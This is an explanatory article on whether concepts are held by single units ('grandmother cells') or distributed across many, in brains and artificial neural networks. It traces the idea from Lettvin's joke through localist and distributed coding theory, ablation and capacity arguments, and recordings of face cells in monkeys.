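# Grandmother cells in neural networks: are concepts held by single units or spread across many?

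## What is a grandmother cell, and how does the idea apply to an artificial network?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one specific person or thing, such as a person's own grandmother, and to nothing else. It responds whether she is seen in person, in a photograph or from the side. The rival view is that the brain represents a grandmother through a pattern of activity across many cells, each of which also takes part in the patterns for other people and things. Neuroscientists have argued over these two views since the early 1970s. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, which are loosely modelled on the brain. A network that recognises wheels might have a single unit that stands for wheels, or it might represent them only as a pattern across many units.

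### Lettvin's story

The name comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told students in a course on perception and knowledge. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints a version abridged from a letter Lettvin sent to the physiologist Horace Barlow in 1995.

Its hero is Akakhi Akakhievitch, a great but unknown neurosurgeon in the Urals, who believes that ideas are stored in particular cells. He looks for the cells that hold a very basic idea, mother, and finds about 18,000 of them. Each responds only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, upright or upside down, a photograph or a caricature. Akakhievitch is writing up the result and thinking of the Nobel Prize when Portnoy, the narrator of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, staggers into his office. The great trouble of Portnoy's life is his overbearing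 mother. The surgeon promises relief, operates, and destroys the mother cells one by one.

In the recovery room, Akakhievitch questions Portnoy, who remembers his father but cannot say whom his father married. Portnoy remembers a red dress and slippers that moved about the house, blintzes on Thursday nights, and screaming about the girls he went out with, but he has no idea who wore the dress, cooked the blintzes or did the screaming. He still understands what a mother is but has lost the idea of his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

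Gross dates Lettvin's joke to 1967 in his abstract and to about 1969 in his text. The later date fits better, at least for a version with Portnoy in it, because Roth's novel came out in January 1969. The 1967 date is probably a slip, since in the same abstract Gross places a 1967 book by the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski a few years before the joke. Few people knew where the phrase came from until the mid-1990s, according to Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*. By then neuroscientists had been using it seriously for two decades.

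### Two tests in one joke

Lettvin's story contains a fairly exact hypothesis. The cells are specific, so they do not respond to fathers or blintzes. They respond however their subject is presented, so they cannot be responding to a particular shape or colour on the retina. There are also thousands of copies. Gross counts this redundancy as part of the idea, since many cells could share the same response properties, and losing one or two would then not erase a person's concept of their grandmother.

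The version with a single cell per grandmother is much easier to argue against. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch give two reasons to reject it in *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (Scientific American, 2013). If only one cell among billions fired for a given person, an experimenter would have almost no chance of finding it. And if disease or an accident destroyed that cell, all memory of the person would be lost, which they think is extremely unlikely.

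Akakhievitch applies two tests. In the response test, he shows the brain many things and records which of them make a cell fire. In the removal test, he destroys the cells and finds out what the patient can no longer do. His questions about the father and the blintzes are a control, because they show that the damage affects only the concept of the mother.

Neither test can replace the other. A cell might fire for every picture of a mother yet have no influence on anything the patient does, so destroying it would change nothing. Conversely, cutting the optic nerves would stop Portnoy from recognising his mother by sight, but that would not make them mother cells. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch also point out that the response test can never be complete, because an experimenter cannot try every possible concept. A cell that fired for only one person might also have fired for something the experimenter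 didn't show.

The two tests in Lettvin's joking letter suggest different things about what the 18,000 cells represent. The cells respond to any mother, but removing them takes away only Portnoy's idea of his own mother and leaves the general idea intact. The same ambiguity appears in the serious literature. Barwich found that neuroscientists used "grandmother cell" both for a cell that responds to a particular grandmother and for one that responds to grandmothers as a category, often side by side. It was also unclear whether such a cell should respond to her voice, or to the smell of her house, as well as to her face. Gross says that the original idea covered all the senses and that later writers narrowed it to vision.

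### Popes, cardinals and gnostic units

People had discussed similar ideas seriously before the joke. William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890) describes a "pontifical" cell as a possible explanation of how one undivided consciousness could correspond to a brain with many separate parts. In this theory, every brain cell has its own private consciousness, and ours belongs to one central cell, where the effects of all the others combine. James objected that no cell or group of cells in the brain has the pre-eminence the theory needs. He also argued that a cell is itself made of molecules, so anyone looking for a true unit has no good reason to stop at the cell and will end up attributing consciousness to atoms.

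Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch trace the grandmother cell back to James, but the link is weak because James's pontifical cell would hold everything a person experiences, while a grandmother cell represents only one subject. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (Edwards, 2016) separates two meanings that writers have given the same phrase. One is the "me" cell, and the other is a cell at the top of a pyramid of recognition, with one such cell for dogs, another for cats and another for grandmother. Only the second meaning is relevant to where concepts are represented.

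In *Man on His Nature* (1940), the physiologist Charles Sherrington took up James's phrase and rejected the pontifical cell in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell" (quoted in Gross). Like James, he was writing about consciousness, but people have used his phrase ever since to express the view that single cells mean little on their own.

Konorski's proposal was about recognition from the start. In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), which Lettvin did not know, he predicted that single cells, which he called "gnostic" units, respond to complex things such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. Cells for the same category would lie together in a "gnostic field", and damage to a field would cause an agnosia, in which a person can still see things of one kind but can't recognise them. Gross traces the idea to three bodies of work. David Hubel and Torsten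 Wiesel had recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that cells at successive stages responded to more and more specific stimuli. Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin had shown that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, low on the side of the brain, became bad at telling objects apart by sight. Konorski also knew of human patients who had lost the ability to recognise faces. His evidence therefore included both kinds used in Akakhievitch's tests, since the recordings showed what cells respond to and the injuries showed what is lost when cells are removed, although no one had yet applied both tests to the same cells.

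Gross calls gnostic units "virtually identical" to grandmother cells. Barwich thinks that equating them did harm, because more than one kind of code can produce a localised response to a complex object. The brain injuries support only the looser idea of gnostic units, since patients with face blindness have trouble recognising faces in general, whereas the surgeon in Lettvin's story removed the concept of one woman. Konorski's prediction helped prepare Gross's laboratory for the cells it later reported in monkeys, which responded selectively to faces and hands.

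In 1972 Barlow took a middle position, proposing that a small number of cells together represent a percept, because he thought no single cell could represent everything about it. He named them cardinal cells, since cardinals rank below popes and there are more of them. In Edwards's account, Barlow doubted that a grandmother was important enough to have her own cell, and suggested perhaps a thousand cardinal cells, each for one aspect of her, such as a mouth or a nose. The cells would combine as words do in a sentence. Each has a definite job, as in Lettvin's story, but the cell for a certain nose could help to represent anyone with that nose. Edwards finds this odd because a thousand cells that respond to features have not yet recognised anybody, so further cells downstream must receive all those signals, and some of these must fire for grandmother while others stay silent.

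### Labelled lines and convergence

Gross identifies two older ideas on which any grandmother cell depends. The first is the labelled line, a cell whose activity stands for one particular property because of what the cell connects to, whatever the timing or rhythm of its firing. Edwards gives an example, though to make a different point. When a spinal disc presses on a nerve root in the lower back, the pain is in the foot. The nerve comes from the foot, so activity in it is felt there, whatever caused the activity. Johannes Müller made this a general doctrine of the senses in 1838, but an early form of the idea is much older. In the second century Galen, physician to the gladiators at Pergamon, saw that cutting some nerves abolished sensation and cutting others abolished movement, and concluded that the nerves differed in their connections. In 1927 Edgar Adrian and Rachel Matthews demonstrated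 the principle for single fibres in the conger eel, where activity in one fibre of the optic nerve signals light on one part of the retina.

The second idea is convergence. Each cell in the visual system gathers signals from many cells at the stage before it, so it can respond to a combination that no earlier cell detects. In Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, cells at later stages were more selective for the shape of a stimulus and less sensitive to its position on the retina. A grandmother cell needs both properties in extreme form. One could imagine cells for edges leading to cells for corners, then tables, then individual people, but Hubel and Wiesel warned in 1965 that the stages they had studied went only a short way towards explaining how anyone perceives everyday shapes. Convergence can occur without the number of cells shrinking towards one at the top. Edwards notes that later stages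 have at least as many cells as earlier ones, and that recognition shows up as a few cells firing while many stay silent.

### From cells to units

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its smallest part is the unit, which many papers call a neuron. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces any negative total with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

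$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is the constant. An input with a positive weight raises the activation, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

Units that work side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In an image network, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Engineers choose how many units these layers contain and how they connect, but training determines what each unit responds to. During training, a program runs through a large set of examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A grandmother cell would also have to acquire its role through learning. Barwich quotes a psychologist who liked the term because everyone has a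 different grandmother, so the wiring could not be innate.

Many image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image to produce a grid of activations, called a channel, that shows where a certain pattern occurs. Because all positions in a channel share the same weights, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit.

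An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, makes its decision in the last step. Call the activations of the last hidden layer $h_1, h_2$ and so on. For each class $c$ the network computes a score:

$$z_c = W_{c1}h_1 + W_{c2}h_2 + \dots + b_c$$

$W_{cj}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to class $c$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

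In a toy example, the last hidden layer has three units, which respond to wheels, windows and fur, and there are two classes, "car" and "dog", with the constants at zero. A photograph of a car gives activations of 4, 1 and 0. The weights to "car" are 1, 0.5 and −1, and the weights to "dog" are −0.5, 0 and 2. "Car" then scores 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, "dog" scores −2, and the softmax gives "car" a probability above 99 per cent. Setting the wheel unit's activation to zero lowers the score for "car" to 0.5 and raises the score for "dog" to 0. The answer is still "car", but its probability falls to about 62 per cent.

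The two tests from Lettvin's story correspond to different numbers in this sum. The response test measures the activation, $h_j$. The effect of removing a unit on a class score depends on the product $W_{cj}h_j$, so a unit that responds strongly to wheels has no effect on the score for "car" if the weight between them is zero. Even a large effect on the score may not change the answer, as in the example. For a unit in an earlier layer, no single weight gives the effect, because the unit's influence passes through every later layer.

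The output layer cannot settle the argument about grandmother cells, because designers give it one unit per class. A network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object has a thousand labelled outputs, however its hidden layers work. These outputs do the job that Edwards found missing from Barlow's scheme. The open question concerns the hidden layers, where designers don't assign labels to units.

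Artificial networks first entered this debate as evidence against grandmother cells. Zimmer (2009), in the magazine *Discover*, described face-recognition programs in which no single processor was responsible for any one face. He compared them to a football crowd whose members hold up coloured squares to form a picture. One person may hold up the same colour for several pictures, and each picture exists only in the crowd as a whole. This was a reasonable summary of how people thought about such programs at the time. Anyone with access to a network can check whether it is true, far more easily than in a brain. A researcher can record every unit's activation for millions of images, and can switch any unit off and on again. In a simple image classifier, each unit gives one number per image, or one grid of numbers if it is a channel, so there is also no rhythm of firing to decode.

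Whether a concept is held by one unit or spread across many matters in practice to anyone who needs to know what a model is doing. Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort photographs of moles into harmless and dangerous, and a doctor suspects that it relies on the ruler that appears in some of the photographs. If the network has a ruler unit, the doctor's colleagues can find it, see when it is active, switch it off and check whether the diagnoses change. If "ruler" is instead a pattern over two hundred units that also take part in the patterns for hair and skin texture, a search for a ruler unit will find nothing, even though the network may still rely on the ruler. Switching off some of the two hundred units would also disrupt the patterns for hair and skin texture. And even a unit that responds only to rulers might have almost no effect on the diagnosis.

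## What do localist and distributed codes each predict?

In this debate, a code is a rule that links concepts to patterns of activation. Codes are easiest to define for units that are either on or off. A concept might then have the pattern 0110 on four units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the definitions that most later writers start from. A localist code has one unit for each thing the network represents. A distributed code represents each thing as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

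In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) compares a localist code to a computer keyboard, where each key stands for one character. Internally, the computer represents the same characters with a distributed code, ASCII, in which "B" is 1000010 and "C" is 1000011. No single digit identifies a character as "B".

Distributed codes differ in how many units are on at once. In a dense code, about half the units are on for any one concept, and in a sparse code only a small share are. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that codes with more than half the units on need no separate name, because swapping on and off turns them into codes with fewer than half on and loses no information. Foldiak and Endres also allow a localist code to use a small group of units for each concept, provided that no unit belongs to two groups. Lettvin's 18,000 mother cells would therefore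 count as localist. Some papers, such as *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, use "distributed" as the opposite of "sparse". By Hinton and colleagues' definition, however, a sparse code is still distributed if its units each take part in several concepts.

Activations are graded, so a workable definition has to allow for weak responses. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, Page (2017) calls a model localist for faces if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds more strongly to that face than to any other. The unit may respond more weakly to similar faces. For example, a unit for Page's great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of Page's grandmother, who looked like her, but not to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks.

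Whether a code is localist or distributed depends on which things it is considered to represent. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a 1981 model of reading. Its letter layer has one unit for each letter in each position, so it is localist for letters. The same layer is distributed for words, because "time" turns on four units, each of which also turns on for other words.

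### Single-purpose units and coverage

The word "localist" covers two claims that writers often confuse. The first is that every unit stands for only one concept, and the second is that every concept has its own unit. Either claim can be true without the other.

A layer might have four units, one each for wheels, windows, wings and fur. All four would be single-purpose, but coverage would fail because there is no unit for "car". The layer would represent a car by turning on the wheel and window units together, and an aeroplane by turning on the wing unit as well. Barlow's cardinal cells would work like this, with cells for a nose or a mouth but none for grandmother.

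In a layer with five units and three concepts, unit 1 might respond only to mothers, unit 2 only to fathers and unit 3 only to dogs, while unit 4 responds to mothers and dogs and unit 5 to fathers and dogs. Every concept then has a unit that responds only to it, even though two of the five units respond to more than one concept.

Jeffrey Bowers and Page, two prominent defenders of localist theories, define them differently on this point. Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, describes single-purpose units. In his definition, quoted in Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), a unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly help to represent anything else. Page's definition requires coverage, and Page accepts that the same model may also contain distributed representations.

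The difference affects what an experiment can prove. One unit that responds to both mothers and dogs shows that not every unit is single-purpose, but it doesn't disprove coverage, because mothers may still have their own unit elsewhere. To disprove coverage for mothers, a researcher would have to check every unit, which is possible in an artificial network but not in a brain. Finding one unit that responds only to mothers establishes neither claim, since other units may be mixed and other concepts may have no unit of their own.

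### How many concepts fit?

The best-known argument for distributed codes is that they can represent far more. With ten on/off units, a localist code has room for ten concepts. If each concept turns on exactly three units, the number of possible concepts is the number of ways to choose three units from ten:

$$\binom{10}{3} = \frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 120$$

If any combination of units can stand for a concept, each extra unit doubles the number of patterns. Ten units have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, including the one with every unit off. But each unit becomes less informative by itself. A unit is on for 36 of the 120 concepts in the three-unit code, and for 512 of the 1,024 patterns in the dense code.

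With a thousand units, a localist code can represent a thousand concepts, while a sparse code that turns on just ten units per concept can represent about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$. Dense codes have more capacity than anyone could use. Foldiak and Endres estimate that about 40 on/off cells would be enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern.

Hinton and colleagues describe a less obvious gain for things that vary continuously, such as the position of a dot on a screen. A localist scheme divides the screen into small squares with one unit each. A hundred units make a ten-by-ten grid, so accuracy along one side grows only with the square root of the number of units. The alternative, coarse coding, gives each unit a large circular zone that overlaps with many others, and the dot must lie where all the active zones overlap. As the dot moves, the pattern changes each time it crosses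 the edge of a zone. The more edges it crosses, the more positions the code can tell apart. For $n$ units with zones of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, the result is

$$\text{accuracy} \propto n\, r^{k-1}$$

In a distributed code where each unit responds to a zone of possible features, larger zones make each unit less precise but the whole code more accurate. If it takes six numbers to describe an edge in space, doubling the radius of the zones makes the code 32 times as accurate. The method fails when many features are close together, because each zone then contains several.

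These calculations do not rule out localist codes in the brain. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the physicists Collins and Jin distinguish what the senses might deliver from what a person has stored. A hundred on/off cells can form about $10^{30}$ patterns, far more than the number of cells in any brain, so no localist code could cover every possible input. But memory needs units only for what the person has learned. Collins and Jin conclude that localist cells could do the recognising, but only if a distributed code supplies their input.

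### Two concepts at once

Distributed codes have a cost when several concepts are present together. Suppose that four units represent four concepts:

| Concept | Pattern |
|---|---|
| mother | 1100 |
| father | 0011 |
| dog | 1010 |
| car | 0101 |

Mother and father together give 1111, but so do dog and car, so a later layer that receives 1111 cannot distinguish the two pairs. If each of the four units represented one concept instead, any combination of the four concepts would be readable.

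The ambiguity is worse if units can only be on or off, because a unit then looks the same whether one concept or two have turned it on. Four units have six patterns with two units on. If each pattern represents one concept, there are 15 possible pairs of concepts, and each pair turns on exactly the same units as two other pairs.

Földiák calls a concept a "ghost" item if it seems to be present only because other concepts have turned on all its units. In Földiák's comparison, dense codes can represent one item at a time, sparse codes several and localist codes any number. Sparse codes handle several items well because ghosts become rare as layers grow. In the code with ten active units out of a thousand, two concepts turn on at most 20 units. If the code assigns patterns at random, the chance that a given third concept has all ten of its units among those 20 is less than one in $10^{18}$.

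Hinton and colleagues discuss a version of this ambiguity called the binding problem. In their example, a screen shows two dots, and one group of units represents the dots' columns while another represents their rows. The active units show which two columns and which two rows contain a dot, but not which column goes with which row. Having a unit for every combination of column and row would solve the problem but would require many more units.

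In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov, Damian and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity explains why some brain cells are so selective. They trained a network to hold several words in short-term memory at once, and it learned highly selective units. "Superposition" now more often means the proposal, set out in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), that a layer holds more features than it has units by overlaying them.

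### Predictions

The three codes lead to different expectations about experiments on a network or a brain.

| | Localist | Sparse distributed | Dense distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What one unit responds to** | One concept strongly, perhaps similar ones weakly | A small share of concepts | About half of all concepts |
| **Removing one unit** | One concept disappears, or none if the unit has copies | Slightly more errors on a few concepts | Slightly more errors on many concepts |
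| **Wider damage** | Concepts disappear one at a time, later if they have copies | Accuracy falls gradually | Accuracy falls gradually |
| **Learning a fact about one item** | No effect on similar items without extra connections | Spreads to items with overlapping patterns | Spreads widely and can disturb unrelated items |
| **Rotating the axes** | Units lose their single concepts | Usually becomes denser | Stays dense |

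Selectivity is a poor way to tell the codes apart when a researcher can show only a few things. Collins and Jin discuss a memory model by the physicist John Hopfield in which 50 of 1,000 units represent each person. The code is fully distributed, and each unit is on for about 5 per cent of people. If an experimenter shows 20 people, a unit has a 36 per cent chance of responding to none of them and a 38 per cent chance of responding to exactly one. So more than half of the units that respond at all would look like grandmother cells.

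It also matters how closely related the things are that a unit responds to. Plaut and McClelland call this dimension perplexity and distinguish it from sparsity, because even a unit that responds to very few things may respond to unrelated ones.

The two codes make clearer predictions about what happens when a unit is removed. In the 1981 reading model, deleting the unit for "time" means that the model no longer recognises "time" as a word. Hinton and colleagues removed units from a distributed network that had learned the meanings of 20 three-letter words. Each of the 20 units in its middle layer took part in many words, and after training the network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, and no single word was lost. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures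 it produced the exact meaning of a different word.

If several units code for the same concept, a localist code predicts no loss until an experimenter removes all of them, as Akakhievitch did. The prediction also depends on how the units are wired. In *Grandmother cells*, Thomas and French (2016) describe three ways to connect a cell that responds only to grandmother. A dead-end cell receives signals but does not influence behaviour. A bottleneck cell carries nearly all the signals that lead to behaviour. An integrated cell works alongside a distributed pattern that is strong enough without it. All three would pass the response test, but only the loss of the bottleneck cell would stop someone from recognising their grandmother.

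Thomas and French consider the integrated arrangement the most likely. Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex during a task that involved telling pictures of trees from other pictures. From the cells' activity, a computer program could identify which kind of picture the monkey had seen 83 per cent of the time. Leaving out the 57 cells that responded to only one category made no significant difference, while leaving out 49 more broadly tuned cells made the program much less accurate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed cells only from the data, so the result shows which cells carried the information but not which ones the monkey used. None of the selective cells responded to every picture in its category, so none was a tree cell by Page's definition.

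Localist codes can withstand damage if their units are duplicated, although many people expect distributed codes to survive it better. Földiák calculates that duplicating a unit that works 99 per cent of the time raises reliability to 99.99 per cent, if the two copies fail independently. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, tested the effect of noise on networks that sorted strings of zeros and ones into ten classes. They used dropout, which switches off a random share of hidden units during training. If the share is 20 per cent, a fully distributed pattern loses about a fifth of its information every time, while a single localist unit is unaffected 80 per cent of the time. The average number of localist units per network rose from about 18 without dropout to 74 at 90 per cent dropout. It was 16 and 21 at the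 more usual levels of 20 and 50 per cent, so ordinary dropout made little difference.

Recovery from damage may distinguish the codes better than damage itself. Hinton and colleagues added random noise to the connections of their word network, which cut its accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, and then retrained it on only some of the words. Its accuracy on the other words improved too, although they were unrelated in meaning to the retrained ones. Every connection helped to store every word, so retraining on some words also repaired the connections for the rest. In a network with a separate unit for each word, retraining some words would not improve the others in this way.

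Shared connections also let a network generalize new facts to similar concepts. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the units that are on for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are on for "gorilla", so the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes weaken the link between onions and the units that all apes share, and the liking becomes specific to chimpanzees. In a localist code, changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit leaves the gorilla unit unchanged, so the designer has to add connections between similar concepts for the network to generalize in the same way.

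Spreading activity over many units isn't enough for useful generalisation; the units must also stand for properties that similar things share. Földiák notes that a sparse code could assign patterns at random, in which case the pattern for a gorilla would have no more in common with the pattern for a chimpanzee than with the one for a teapot. He rates sparse codes as good at generalising, while *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* identifies weaker generalisation as an especially serious drawback of sparseness.

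Rotation is easiest to see with two units, whose activations give the position of a point on a graph with one axis per unit. In a localist code, mother might be at (1, 0) and father at (0, 1). Turning the points by 45 degrees moves mother to (0.71, 0.71) and father to (−0.71, 0.71). Each concept now involves both units, and neither unit belongs to one concept. But the next layer can compute exactly the same scores as before. If $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ the next layer's weights and $R$ the rotation, then reversing the rotation in the weights cancels it:

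$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh$$

Foldiak and Endres make the same point about invertible linear transformations, which preserve what a linear layer can decode from the code but may greatly change how sparse the code is.

Comparing units with randomly chosen directions is a fairer test than counting selective units. Units should be much more selective than random directions if the layer is localist, and about equally selective if units have no special role in the code. There is some reason to expect a special role even without a full localist code, because the function that turns negative totals into zero acts on each unit separately. Rotating the totals before that step would therefore change what the network computes.

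### Do selective cells favour localist theories?

The main dispute over these predictions began with *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (Bowers, 2009). Bowers challenged parallel distributed processing (PDP), an approach to psychology that models the mind with networks of simple units. Hinton and colleagues' chapter is one of PDP's founding texts. Experimenters had found brain cells that responded to very few of the stimuli they presented, and Bowers thought localist models explained such cells better than PDP did.

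Plaut and McClelland replied that PDP models produce selective units too. In these models, training determines what hidden units respond to. It tends to produce dense codes when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser codes when similar inputs need different outputs, as with words and faces, because sparser codes reduce interference. Bowers had written that local codes in PDP models would falsify one of the approach's core assumptions, but Plaut and McClelland denied that dense codes had ever been an assumption of PDP.

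Gale, Martin and Bowers later found that usually up to 10 per cent of the hidden units in the simple networks they trained were localist. This supports Plaut and McClelland's claim that ordinary training can produce selective units, and Bowers's complaint that researchers had assumed otherwise and seldom looked. But if both kinds of theory allow for a few very selective units, finding some does not favour either.

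Plaut and McClelland also accused Bowers of confusing activity with knowledge. Bowers had said that what matters is what a cell codes for, not what it responds to, but he did not define "codes for". Plaut and McClelland took the phrase to refer to where a system stores its knowledge, which in a network is in the weights. In the reading model, the word "time" activates many units, but only one unit's connections hold the knowledge that "time" is a word. Nearly all of Bowers's evidence came from recordings of activity, which cannot show where the knowledge is stored. Removing units can provide better evidence.

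Their hardest question for localists was which things get a unit. McClelland's maternal grandmother, Mrs Shaffer, is an easy case, but they also asked about one of the tulips on McClelland's dining table and the slice of toast that Bowers might have eaten on the morning of 28 February 2009. That slice existed for only one breakfast, so nobody can recognise it from past experience of it. If localists give a unit to toast in general, the unit can't distinguish the many kinds of toast. They can add units for narrower kinds, but wherever they stop, they will leave out some distinction that matters in some situation. If they give a unit to every slice ever seen and let all these units contribute to recognising the next one, knowledge of toast is spread over many units and the theory is no longer localist.

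Bowers answered in 2010 (quoted in his later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*) that the theory requires units only for familiar things that a person can identify. McClelland needs a unit for that particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and he recognises a tulip when the unit's activation passes a threshold. Each tulip might look different because of the particular set of cells active at all levels of the visual system.

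This gives localists a usable rule, since psychologists can test what a person can identify without recording from any cells. It also means that an experiment with unfamiliar faces cannot refute localists, as Bowers, Martin and Gale argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. Bowers describes the objection as a shortage of cells, but Plaut and McClelland's argument was mainly about distinctions within a class. Bowers concedes a good deal on that point, because he leaves the differences between tulips to a pattern over many cells. The remaining, narrower disagreement is whether recognizing tulips depends on tulip units, as Bowers expects and Plaut and McClelland do not.

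Bowers and Max Coltheart also disagreed about what counts as a grandmother cell. Bowers calls a familiar person a category, while Coltheart, in a comment below the post, objected that a grandmother is one thing, not a class of things. Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, reserves the term for cells that respond to a single object and uses Konorski's "gnostic unit" for cells that respond to a whole category. Coltheart counts both kinds of cell as localist, so the disagreement does not affect the predictions.

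*Measuring sparseness in the brain* (Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, 2010), a second comment on Bowers's paper, questioned whether the categories were useful. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman argued that distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data. They proposed describing codes by a measure of sparseness, and thought that the brain probably uses different codes in different areas. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, had also rejected a strict division between localist and distributed codes, because single cells respond to certain patterns of input in both. Page disagrees, and says that a model cannot be "semi-localist".

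Quian Quiroga and Kreiman are right about the practical difficulty, as the calculation for Hopfield's model shows. But a sparseness measure can't replace the distinction between localist and distributed codes, because it leaves out what the units stand for. A code that assigns random patterns can be exactly as sparse as one whose units stand for noses and mouths. Földiák, who favours sparse coding, considers the meaning of the units much more important than sparseness.

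### One output unit per class

The output layer of an image classifier, where designers assign one unit to each class, is a hard case for these definitions. After successful training, each unit responds most strongly to its own class. By Page's definition, the layer is therefore localist for those classes, with both coverage and single-purpose units, but this is trivial because the designers chose the assignment. *Multilayer Perceptrons* (Marcus, 2003) describes the same kind of scheme in models of language, where each output unit corresponds to a word.

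Even this layer is localist only for the classes on its list. If the list includes poodles, beagles and dalmatians but has no general class for dogs, then "dog" is a pattern over several output units, and those units are also part of the patterns for "pet" and "animal".

Gale and colleagues found that networks with one output unit per class developed very few localist hidden units, while networks whose answers were patterns over 50 output units developed many more. They counted a hidden unit as localist only if its activations for all members of one class were separate from its activations for everything else. They suggest that a network benefits from a small number of localist units, and that training adds few to the hidden layer when the output layer already provides them. They predict that localist units will be rare in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier and more common in the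 middle and higher layers before it. This may not hold for networks trained on photographs, because the inputs in the study were strings of zeros and ones in which members of a class shared a block of digits, and photographs have no such simple shortcut.

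## What have recordings from brains shown?

Brain cells signal with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which a fine wire near a cell can pick up. Researchers show an animal or a person a series of pictures and count the spikes after each one. Nearly all the biological evidence about grandmother cells comes from this method, which is Akakhievitch's response test.

### Face cells in monkeys

In 1969 and 1972, Charles Gross and colleagues reported cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively for hands or for faces, as Konorski had predicted. Other laboratories began to replicate the result about ten years later, and for some time these cells were the best evidence for grandmother cells. But most of them do not meet a strict definition of a grandmother cell, as Gross acknowledges in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. Even the most selective face cells usually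 fire, more weakly, for various other faces, and different cells are sensitive to different aspects of a face. The hand cells fall short because they responded much less when the experimenters turned the hand away from the cell's preferred orientation, whereas Lettvin's mother cells responded even to a mother upside down.

Researchers found few cells selective for fruit or tree branches, although these also matter to monkeys. Gross suggests that monkeys need to tell individual faces apart more than they need to tell individual bananas apart, and that faces are more alike than anything else a monkey has to distinguish. On this view, a face cell belongs to a group that tells faces apart by its combined activity. Gross allows an exception for some inferior temporal cells that became so specific after training with arbitrary objects that they seem to meet the requirements for a grandmother cell.

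In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao proposed an exact rule for what each face cell computes. They described faces by measurements of shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and of appearance, which covers the surface of the face once differences in shape are set aside. By the count in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, about 50 shared axes span this space of faces. The rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* also uses, is a weighted sum:

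$$r = c_1f_1 + c_2f_2 + \dots + c_0$$

Here $r$ is the cell's response, the $f$'s are the measurements of the face, and the $c$'s are constants that define that cell's preferred axis. An artificial unit computes the same kind of sum before its final step.

Suppose a face has only two measurements, and a cell has weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 5. A grandmother whose face measures (1, 2) gives a response of 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. A stranger whose face measures (2, 0) gives 4 + 0 + 5 = 9, so this cell's response does not distinguish them. A second cell with weights of 1 and −1 and the same constant responds with 4 to the grandmother and 7 to the stranger, and the two responses together identify each face. With 50 measurements, at least 50 cells with different axes would be needed to identify a face exactly. *Simple and complex cells revisited* contrasts this code with the grandmother cell hypothesis,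 because an axis cell responds equally to all faces that differ from one another only in directions at right angles to its axis.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code". Researchers had long reported that face cells vary in their responses to individual faces, and had proposed that populations of cells recognise faces. Rossion and Taubert call the alternative, one cell for one face, a straw man. This is too dismissive, because Bowers and Roy both defend versions of that idea.

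A more important limitation is that researchers had tested the axis code only with unfamiliar faces, according to *Temporal multiplexing*. These tests cannot refute Bowers, whose theory covers only familiar things. A cell's axis can also change. The recordings in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* show that face cells first use an axis suited to detecting faces, then switch to more varied axes about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears.

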